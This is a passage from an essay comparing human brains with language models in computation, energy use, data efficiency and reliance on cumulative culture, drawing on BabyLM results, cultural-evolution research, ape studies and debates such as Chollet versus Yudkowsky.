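| 10<sup>13</sup> (low end of range) | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 6,000 | 80,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (middle) | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 60 | 800 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> (high end of range) | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.6 | 8 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> (probably more than enough) | 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 0.00006 | 0.0008 |

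Within Carlsmith's range, the ratio of Llama's training computation to the computation a human brain does in 20 years varies by a factor of 10,000. At the low end of the range for the brain, Llama's training used far more computation than the brain, and at the high end it used slightly less. Grok 4's training used more than the brain throughout the range. If the brain needed 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, though, each model's training would have used less than a thousandth of the brain's 20-year total.

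The brain's total covers learning and everything else it does in those years, because a brain learns as it runs. A model's computation for training and for use can be counted separately, and using it takes much less than training it. Writing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. At 50 tokens a second, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, near the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

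Carlsmith warns against relying heavily on any of these numbers. He isn't a neuroscientist, and he thinks the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. Neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also estimated how much computation would be enough rather than the minimum needed, so software quite unlike the brain might need far less.

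Besides performing operations, a computer has to store data and fetch it in time, or its processor sits idle. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* therefore compares brains and computers by how often signals travel along connections. It puts the brain at between 0.18 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> such journeys a second. The supercomputer that then held the record managed 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so by this measure the brain was between roughly equal to it and nearly thirty times as powerful. The range is narrower than Carlsmith's, but the estimate still rests on a rough count of synapses and on how often neurons fire.

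### Energy

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 20 years that adds up to 3,500 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as a European household uses in a year. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At that power, the chips alone would use nearly 22 million kilowatt-hours, about 6,000 times what the brain uses in 20 years.

The comparison looks very different for a model in use. Google said in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 43 seconds. If the answer saves someone an hour of drafting, the model has used less energy than the person's brain would have in that hour. A model that works on a programming task for hours uses far more energy. Developers train a model once and can then run many copies of it, while every person has to grow up separately. The electricity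 used to train Llama comes to about two kilowatt-hours per person when divided among ten million users.

Fellous and colleagues attribute much of the difference to hardware. A digital computer simulates a neural network by moving numbers between memory and processor, whereas in a brain the physical and chemical behaviour of the cells is itself the computation. They hope analogue chips will bring similar savings. Such a chip could run the same model on far less power and give essentially the same answers.

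### How many words a child hears

Children have roughly adult grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A child in a home with little conversation may have heard only six million words by that age, while a 20-year-old who reads constantly may have encountered 400 million. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay, gives a deliberately unrealistic upper limit of 105 million words by the age of four, for a child who hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

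Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion training tokens are about 12 trillion words, since a token averages around three-quarters of an English word. That is more than 200,000 times what the typical five-year-old has heard and about 30,000 times what the keen reader has encountered. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

These ratios overstate the gap in one respect, because the model learns much more from its text than the child does. A five-year-old learns one or two languages from fifty million words, while Llama's training text covers dozens of languages, several programming languages, chemistry and case law. Comparing how efficiently the two learn requires training a model on as much language as a child gets and testing how many of the child's abilities it acquires.

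### Models trained on child-sized text

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to train language models from scratch on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of conversation with children, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The rest is children's stories, film subtitles, adult dialogue and simplified Wikipedia articles. Since 2025, a model may go through its training material no more than about ten times, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists the same limit for this year's English tracks. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit how much computation teams use on each word.

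The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The best results in the review by Bazin and colleagues are 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the top scores in the challenge's new multilingual track from a May 2026 leaderboard snapshot: 80.75 per cent for English, 81.70 for Dutch and 78.60 for Chinese, each on a test in that language.

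GPT-BERT, the model that scored 81 and 86 per cent, learned partly by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, which learned only to predict the next token, scored 75 per cent after training on 100 million words.

Language models score lower on constructions that children rarely hear. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2 got 65 per cent on a test of such constructions. On forming questions it did barely better than chance, even with more text. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", the one in the main clause, to the front. A learner who had learned the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would ask "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children almost never make this mistake, but networks trained on transcripts of conversation with children did not reliably learn to move the verb from the main clause.

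These models do best on grammar. EWoK, which also has models choose between alternatives, tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word track was 59.54, not far above chance. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models came close to a much larger Llama model on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. Each model gets extra training on these tasks before it is tested. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing this training with a plain prompt containing no worked examples, but gave up because models trained on so little text can't yet learn reliably from what is in a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for such learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

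A language model can learn most of the common grammar from about as much language as a child hears, although the model may read each sentence ten times while the child hears it once. But it can't use that text to learn the rest of what a five-year-old knows.

Bazin and colleagues go further and argue that children and language models are different kinds of learner. One reason they give is that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They expected a childlike learner to do better on speech. But as they acknowledge, Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech addressed to them, and these children still learn to talk. The failures on questions are better evidence for their conclusion. They say language models haven't yet disproved the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument that learning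 grammar requires inborn rules of grammar, but they don't claim that he was right.

### Is slower learning weaker learning?

*Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Hassabis told an audience in New Delhi that the brain is "far more sample-efficient" than modern AI and doesn't need the whole internet to learn. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Hardly anyone disputes that people are more sample-efficient than modern AI, but they disagree about what follows from this.

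In a comment on Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi claims that a baby recognises a pattern, while a language model learns through the sheer amount of data. Spelled out, the argument is that a child becomes fluent on tens of millions of words and a model given the same amount doesn't, so the child must be finding general rules that the model misses. On this view, the model compensates because its training data contains something similar to nearly everything people ask it, and its abilities should fail on anything unlike that data.

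LeCun's figures suggest in reply that children get far more data than a word count shows. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his estimate that the internet's text totals about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone, based on 16,000 waking hours, two million optic nerve fibres and roughly one byte per fibre per second. A version that the data scientist Le (2025) relays in *Model Distillation* assumes ten bytes instead and gets 10<sup>15</sup>, so whether the child's total matches the internet's text or is ten times larger depends on the assumed rate.

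LeCun, a critic of language models, uses the estimate to argue that text carries too little information for a system to learn how the world works. But if his numbers are right, a child also learns from a large amount of data. Vision can help with learning the meanings of words. Scientific American reports that a simple model with no built-in assumptions about language learned to match words to images from 61 hours of video and sound recorded from one child's point of view.

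People born blind are a problem for this reply, because they miss nearly all of LeCun's 10<sup>14</sup> bytes and still grow up to reason and talk as well as anyone else. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images used to train recent models. The raw byte count also overstates how much a child has to learn from, because each moment of vision looks much like the one before. Seeing a boy smile doesn't help anyone work out which "is" to move to form a question. Sensory data explain some of the gap, but little of the part that concerns grammar.

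A second reply is that evolution did part of the training by shaping the newborn's brain. On this view, pre-training has to stand in for both evolution and childhood, and a fair comparison would begin after pre-training, when a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The BabyLM results fit this view, since a model needs billions of tokens before it can learn from such examples at all.

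However, evolution can't have given people the knowledge that models get from pre-training. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, most of algebra is much younger, and the genome is far too small to store an adult's knowledge. Evolution can pass on a good way of learning, such as a tendency to look for rules about clauses instead of rules about word order. This explains the child's advantage, but the advantage is still real. A pre-trained model has also acquired some useful tendencies, but how well it learns from a few examples still depends on how close the new task is to its training text.

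Chen and colleagues answer the data argument differently. In a passage that Freschi quotes, they point out that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year, and they conclude that a less efficient learner isn't necessarily less intelligent. They are clearly right if intelligence means what a system can do once trained.

Freschi objects that the example ignores the size of the disparity, which is a factor of many thousands, not ten. Size alone doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, but a learner that needs so much more practice may be learning something different. If the slow master had memorised an enormous number of positions, he would match the other master in ordinary games but play much worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are useless. The way to detect such a difference is to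 test both players on unfamiliar positions. Language models' recent results on newly written mathematics problems and unfamiliar games are evidence that they do more than remember. However, their mistakes on rare kinds of question in BabyLM show how a learner with little data can settle on the wrong rule.

A better objection to the chess example is that the two masters would adapt at different speeds if the rules of chess changed. The fast learner would probably be a master again in a year, while the slow one would need another ten. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency at learning, so by his definition the two were never equally intelligent. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 test it on a small scale, and the best model now does well at them. But the model first needs an enormous amount of training, and what it learns in the games lasts for only one session. Learning a new profession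 on the job, as the chess master would have to relearn his game, is a much harder test.

### Capacity and cost

The energy figures are about cost. Free electricity would let developers train larger models, but it would not improve the answers of a model that is already trained. Computation may also be a matter of cost, but if the brain needs anything like 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, some human abilities that models don't yet have could be out of reach with today's computing budgets.

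The effect of needing many examples depends on whether more data are available. There is plenty of data for English grammar or Python programming, so a system that needs more examples only costs more to train. For a rare disease with 50 recorded cases, or a language with a few hundred speakers and hardly any writing, a system that needs thousands of examples can't acquire the skill unless something it learned elsewhere carries over. Developers can produce more practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but they can't produce more cases of a rare disease. Of all the differences in quantity between brains and language models, sample efficiency therefore most clearly affects what a model can do.

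## How much of human intelligence comes from culture

People learn from few examples, but often someone else has prepared good examples for them. A pupil can learn the quadratic formula in an afternoon because mathematicians in several civilisations spent well over two thousand years working towards it. Crediting the brain with solving quadratic equations therefore requires deciding how much of the credit belongs to that history.

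### The ratchet

Researchers call this build-up cumulative culture. Derex (2026), in *Cumulative Culture*, defines it as the gradual accumulation of improvements across people and generations, which leads to things no single person could have invented. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compare it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forward but can't slip back. Someone invents a crude version of a tool, someone else improves it, learners adopt the improved version, and the next improvement starts from there.

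*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Inuit hunters in West Greenland came to put keels on their kayaks. A kayak veered off course whenever a hunter put down his paddle to aim a gun. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help, and then fastened a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail, but younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because Reimer was so successful. Embarrassed by their clumsy versions, they hid them below the waterline, and by accident this kept the kayak steady enough for shooting. Over the next fifty years hunters refined the plate into the modern keel.

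Chimpanzees may be capable of a step or two of cumulative culture. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argues that some of their techniques, such as cracking nuts with stones, built up in stages. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have inferred this history rather than observed it. In *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013) gave captive chimpanzees a tube for getting juice through a small hole. Some dipped the tube, while others sucked through it, a more efficient technique that chimpanzees could learn from a member of their group. Nobody has recorded a long series of such improvements in apes.

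The ratchet isn't automatic in humans either. Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, asked 80 children aged four to six to build something as tall as possible from plasticine and sticks. The children worked in chains of ten, and each saw what earlier children had built. Children in the chains didn't get beyond what children could build on their own.

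### Explorers, poisonous roots and fish

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich often uses stranded explorers to show how much people depend on inherited knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships, a large library and three years of food to look for the North West Passage. The following year ice trapped the ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

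Boyd and colleagues describe what it took to catch one seal in winter. The hunter had to find a breathing hole in the ice, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and probe its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole with snow, fixed a bit of down over the remaining gap, and stood motionless in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. A clever naval officer might have thought of any one of these steps, but he would have had to work out all of them, as well as the harpoon, before his food ran out.

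This example is open to good objections. Franklin's expedition had 129 men to feed and Amundsen's had seven, while the Netsilik lived in small groups and sometimes went hungry. The island might not have fed another hundred people even if they had been expert hunters. Collections of such stories can also leave out the people who coped, because disasters are more memorable. Ada Blackjack, an Iñupiat woman who grew up at a mission in Alaska without learning to hunt, went to Wrangel Island in 1921 as a seamstress for four men. She taught herself to trap foxes and shoot seals, and was the only one of the five to survive.

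Franklin's men had a culture of their own, including language, guns and a naval education, and some of their habits may have kept them from trying what would have worked. Blackjack's rifle and traps were also products of culture. So the explorers' fate is only indirect evidence of how someone with no culture at all would manage, but such a person seems unlikely to do better.

Food preparation is clearer evidence, because people can follow a procedure successfully without knowing why it works. Bitter manioc, a root that feeds millions of people, contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* relays Henrich's account of how long soaking and toasting make it edible. Small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over time, and people can't taste them. A cook is safer copying her mother than judging by her own experience, because if she shortened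 the process, the food would still taste fine and she might fall ill only much later.

In Fiji, women avoid certain sea creatures during pregnancy and breastfeeding, which reduces fish poisoning when it is especially dangerous. Boyd and colleagues report that the women share the same taboos but give quite different reasons. If the women had worked out the taboos from a theory of fish poisoning, we would expect their reasons to agree.

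### Cultural brains and collective brains

Some researchers think that evolution enlarged the human brain mainly so that people could learn such things from one another. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, call this the cultural brain hypothesis. The human brain is about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses a lot of energy, so its size must have brought some benefit that made up for the energy. On their account, a larger brain can store more know-how, and know-how such as cooking provides the extra calories that a larger brain needs. Larger groups have more know-how to learn, and a longer childhood gives people time to learn it.

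Muthukrishna and Henrich built a computer simulation of this feedback, in which cumulative culture took off only under a narrow set of conditions. For example, people had to copy accurately and live in sociable groups. The process was also more likely to start if their ancestors were already good at learning alone, because otherwise there was little worth copying. Individual intelligence therefore matters even in a theory that attributes most of human intelligence to culture.

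The related collective brain hypothesis attributes invention to whole societies. *The origins of human cumulative culture* mentions a group of BaYaka people in Congo who know 32 medicinal plants between them, though no individual knows them all. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that the rate of innovation depends on how many people there are, how well they are connected and how differently they think, so the same person will seem more creative in a larger network. But if people are too closely connected, a whole society may adopt the first decent solution and give up on alternatives that would eventually have been better.

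In a simple model, copying alone does not make a population better off. Suppose that working out how to hunt in a new place brings in ten units of food and uses up three, so people who learn for themselves gain seven. Copiers use up nothing, so they gain ten if what they copy still works and nothing if the environment has changed since someone discovered it. While copiers are rare, they do better than learners, so copying spreads, and more and more copiers copy other copiers whose information is out of date. Copying stops spreading when it succeeds only 70 per cent of the time, because copiers then gain seven on average, the same as everyone would gain if nobody copied.

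Boyd and colleagues conclude that culture raises a population's abilities only if copying also helps to create better knowledge. That can happen when people work things out for themselves where it is easy and copy where it is hard, slightly improve what they copied, or copy whoever is most successful. For example, a man whose uncle's bow shoots farther than his own may copy its thickness, its taper and the plaiting of its sinew. His bow will improve even if he never learns that only the plaiting mattered.

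### Pinker's cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) points out that people can think of a trap, a poison or a way to detoxify a plant within a lifetime, while plants and animals evolve their defences over many generations and so can't keep up. He calls this way of life the cognitive niche.

One of his examples is how Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon catch armadillos, which live in long burrows. The hunters light pieces of old termite nest at one entrance, because they burn slowly and give off thick smoke, and block the other entrances when they see smoke coming out. Then they listen at the ground for the armadillo and dig. Once, after several holes had turned up nothing, a man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot knocking underground,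 dug there and found the armadillo.

The choice of fuel was probably traditional, and the vine looks more like something a man improvised that day. Pinker accepts that hunters use both inherited and improvised knowledge. He and Boyd disagree about how inherited knowledge arises. Pinker thinks some people understand why a technique works and others learn it from them, while Boyd thinks a good technique can develop without anyone ever understanding it.

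### Faster wheels without better theories

In an experiment published in 2019, Derex, Boyd and two colleagues tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start. French university students worked in 14 chains of five, and each student had five attempts at making the wheel faster. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

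The average speed on a student's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have gone at about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap between the first generation's speed and the maximum. After their attempts, the students took a ten-question test in which they predicted which of two wheels would win a race. The average score was 4.60 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth, so the students' understanding hadn't improved along with the wheels.

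In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. The 32 who got a theory about just one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse than students who received no theory, perhaps because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

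In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the anthropologist Olivier Morin objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students didn't move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that made both acceleration and speed worse. Derex and his colleagues agree that intelligence plays some part, and Derex considers it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or only benefits from it.

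The experiment also didn't test individuals who made all 25 attempts themselves. A single student with that much practice might have built an equally fast wheel. The result is therefore evidence that technology can improve without better understanding, but not that improving this wheel required culture. The wheel was also easy to improve by trial and error because the students could measure the effect of each change within seconds, whereas a cook who changes how she prepares manioc may have to wait years to see the effect.

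### Tasmania and the size of populations

If societies work like brains, larger ones should have better technology, other things being equal. Henrich put this into a mathematical model in 2004. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill z then changes in each generation by

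$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(\gamma + \ln N)$$

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Skill grows only if N is larger than e<sup>α/β − γ</sup>. For a simple tool with α five times β, about 83 people are enough. For a harder one with α eight times β, nearly 1,700 are needed. A smaller population will gradually lose the skill even though everyone copies the best person available.

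Henrich used the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 8,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tool than people on the mainland. They had also stopped making bone tools and catching fish.

In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists rejected both the model and the evidence for it. In many hunter-gatherer societies, children learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best expert. If everyone learned this way, the ln N in the formula would disappear and population size would not affect average skill. Vaesen and his colleagues also pointed out that larger hunter-gatherer groups don't reliably have more complex tools, and that local environmental risk seems to matter more. The Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and other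 fatty animals were better food.

The evidence from Pacific islands is more favourable to Henrich. According to Harvard Magazine, he claims that larger islands had more sophisticated tools for fishing and gathering seafood. In the best-known data set, of ten societies, Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had fewer kinds than Tikopia, with 1,500. These islanders were farmers, so population size might matter for farmers but not for hunter-gatherers.

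People can lose useful technology without choosing to. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older members of an isolated group of Inuit in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and fish spears. They remembered having had them but couldn't make them, and they went without for about 40 years while their numbers fell. When Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools around 1862, the group adopted them at once and its population grew. The case shows that a whole community with normal human brains and a pressing need can fail for decades to reinvent a kayak it knows is possible. It doesn't settle the argument about population size, because the epidemic removed the experts suddenly.

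### Toddlers and apes

If culture does so much, could an ape acquire it too? Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, use a hint about where a reward was, or copy a solution that wasn't obvious.

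| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children were ahead only in the skills they would need for learning from others. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on the physical tasks too, but the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick. At two and a half, a child's brain is already more than twice as large as an adult chimpanzee's, so a larger brain alone didn't give the children an advantage on the physical tasks.

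Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal Science as saying that the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills would be about the same as a chimpanzee's, which makes the equal scores on physical tasks less surprising. The size of the children's lead on social tasks is more informative, though some of it may come from the test itself, since a human ran it and only the children were dealing with their own species. Older children would beat chimpanzees on physical tasks too, but the experiment can't show whether that is because of what they learn from others or because their brains keep developing.

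Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect social learning to explain much of the later lead. In other experiments, an adult opens a puzzle box using some necessary steps and some pointless ones. Children copy every step, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. The chimpanzees get the reward more efficiently, but the children's habit is safer for someone learning to prepare manioc.

Several scientists have raised apes among people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. For a while Gua responded to more spoken phrases than Donald, but she never said a word. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months. Another couple spent years teaching a chimpanzee called Viki to talk, but she learned to say only about four words. Speech was an unfair test, because a chimpanzee's mouth and throat are poorly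 suited to it.

Kanzi, a bonobo, did much better with a keyboard of symbols, which he began to learn by watching researchers teach his adoptive mother. He correctly carried out 72 per cent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. His human upbringing developed abilities that wild bonobos don't show. But his language stayed at roughly a toddler's level while the girl's kept developing, and no ape raised by people has learned to read a newspaper or do long division.

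### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* rejected the idea that a machine able to improve its own design would soon become vastly more intelligent than people. He argued that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent, and that most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in the books, tools and institutions of our civilisation. As evidence, he said that people with extraordinarily high IQs rarely have achievements to match, and that children who grow up without human company develop few human abilities. He also argued that no single human brain has ever designed something more intelligent than itself, and he expected a single artificial one to be limited in the same way.

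Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, replied within weeks, arguing essentially that human brains built civilisation and no other animal's brain has. Chimpanzees had the same planet and as much time. If a modest difference in brains separates a species that builds cities from one that uses sticks to fish for termites, a machine with a better design than ours could make a similarly large difference.

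In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams quotes an earlier statement of Yudkowsky's view and responds with a thought experiment. Aliens drop you in a jungle, alone and with no relevant knowledge. You might find some food, but you couldn't build a rocket, or even design a kayak from scratch. He concludes that individual people are less far ahead of chimpanzees than their achievements suggest.

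The case for culture and the case for the brain each rely on a comparison in which only that factor changes much. People 50,000 years ago had brains about the same size as ours but no writing or algebra, so almost all of the difference between their achievements and ours must come from culture. Gua, a chimpanzee, and Donald, a human child, were raised in the same home with very different brains, so most of the difference in what they could have gone on to learn must come from the brain. Both comparisons are sound, but they can't be combined into a percentage for culture's share of human intelligence, because neither a brain nor a culture produces anything like algebra without the other. Researchers can still study how much a particular piece of culture adds, and they have estimated that an extra year of school raises a person's IQ score by one to five points.

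But one important difference between brains and culture is that people can start a culture from very little. Before the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and communicated with their families by home-made gestures. When new schools in Managua brought hundreds of them together, the children created a sign language that none of their teachers knew, and younger children who joined later made its grammar richer. Chimpanzees given a library for the same length of time would not learn to read it. This supports Yudkowsky, although the Nicaraguan children also needed one another, since a deaf child who stayed at home had the same kind of brain and did not invent a full language.

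In every case we know of, human-level intelligence has needed a human brain, but the brain alone has not been enough. This leaves open whether something else could do the brain's part. The claim that the brain is the only known thing that produces human-level intelligence can therefore refer to two different achievements. One is building up science, mathematics and law from nothing, which no single brain has done and which took large numbers of people many thousands of years. The other is learning enough of them from other people to use them well and perhaps add something, which one person can do in about twenty years. A language model learns from what people have already written, so it should be compared with the individual on the second achievement.

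## Language models as learners from human culture

Researchers disagree about whether language models can gain intelligence by learning from human writing. Some compare a model to a library, which gives people access to other people's knowledge but has no intelligence of its own. Others think that language contains much of what makes people intelligent, so a machine that learns language well enough gains intelligence too.

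### Libraries, markets and Peter Rabbit

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that language models belong with technologies such as writing and markets, and that it is a mistake to see them mainly as intelligent agents. In this view, they are a cultural technology, like writing, print or internet search, because they let people use information that others have gathered. They are also a social technology, like a market. Someone buying copper doesn't need to hear about a strike at a mine, because the price has already gone up. The price summarises what thousands of people know, but it leaves things out, such as the harm done by carbon emissions from smelting. A language model gives a similarly imperfect summary of an enormous body of text, which its users can rework, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery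 metaphors.

On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The chatbot's personality is a storytelling device. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of fictional characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their work, calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

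The comparison helps explain why models tend to be most reliable on subjects that many people have written about. But something can pass on culture and also be intelligent. An interpreter is intelligent and passes on what other people say, and a government bureaucracy, one of Farrell and colleagues' examples of a social technology, is made up of people who think. To show that a language model isn't an intelligent agent, Farrell and colleagues have to show that it lacks something such agents have.

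People and other animals act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could do all this, since human brains do, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from it. That judgment is now too strong about learning from one's own actions, at least on a small scale, because the best AI model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. It is still fair about goals, since people usually decide what a model works on.

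### Ideas that come with the words

Number words such as "seven" illustrate the case for language as a source of intelligence. Very few people could invent them, but children who grow up with them learn them easily. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* describes a vocabulary as thousands of such abstractions, which earlier generations worked out and which are much easier to learn than to reinvent.

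Some deaf adults in Nicaragua who never learned a sign language hold jobs and handle money in a society that uses numbers. When researchers asked them to match the number of objects in a set, they often made mistakes with sets of more than three. Deaf children without a conventional sign language also struggle with tasks about what other people think, and people with aphasia can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic or play chess, but language may have helped them build those abilities in childhood.

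The paper extends the argument to machines. A model that has to predict the next word in recipes, diagnoses and physics lectures does better if it learns about the things the text describes as well as which words tend to occur together. The transformer design alone can't explain a chatbot's range of abilities, since transformers trained to classify images don't acquire anything close to that range. The paper predicts that networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. This remains a prediction, because a fair test would require training comparable networks with and without language and giving both the same problems in a suitable form.

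Supporters of both views agree that a model's abilities depend on ideas that people worked out and wrote down. They disagree about whether learning those ideas makes the model intelligent or only makes it a convenient way for people to access those ideas.

### The argument from borrowing

Behind the library comparison there is often an argument like this:

1. A language model's competence comes from human minds.
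2. Competence that comes from other minds is borrowed, and what is borrowed is not one's own.
3. A language model therefore has no competence of its own, so it is not a source of intelligence.

A doctor who treats pneumonia learned almost everything she knows about it from teachers, textbooks and other people's research. If the second premise were true, she would have no medical competence of her own, and neither would most of her teachers. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* ends with the point that human intelligence, like that of language models, depends on the mental labour of countless people.

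A defender of the premise could revise it to distinguish copying an answer from learning a method. We can tell which a pupil has done by changing the numbers in an algebra exercise. If she has learned the quadratic formula, she can solve the new equation, and we say that she can do algebra even though someone else invented the formula. A library fails this test because books cannot solve new equations. Language models pass it in many subjects, including research-level mathematics. The revised premise therefore counts only against abilities that fail when the problem changes.

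The first premise is also not quite true, because part of what a model learns in reinforcement learning comes from which of its own attempts work.

The doctor still differs from the model in an important way, because humans as a group created medicine, algebra and language with nobody to learn them from. The deaf children in Managua repeated a small part of this when they created a sign language. The doctor took no part in that history, and it doesn't make her better at treating pneumonia, but it is evidence of what brains like hers can do without a textbook. Language models have no such record, so we need other evidence of whether they can, alone or in groups, go beyond what people have taught them.

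### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Gopnik had already begun to test this in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). She and her colleagues predicted that language models would be good at imitation, which applies existing knowledge, and worse at innovation, which goes beyond it. They asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several models how to reach a goal without the usual tool. For example, to draw a circle without a compass, participants could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot is the right answer, but people associate compasses with rulers much more often than with teapots. In a separate imitation task, participants had to say which object goes best with a compass, and there the ruler is right. Guessing would score 33 per cent on either task.

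| | Imitation task | Innovation task |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
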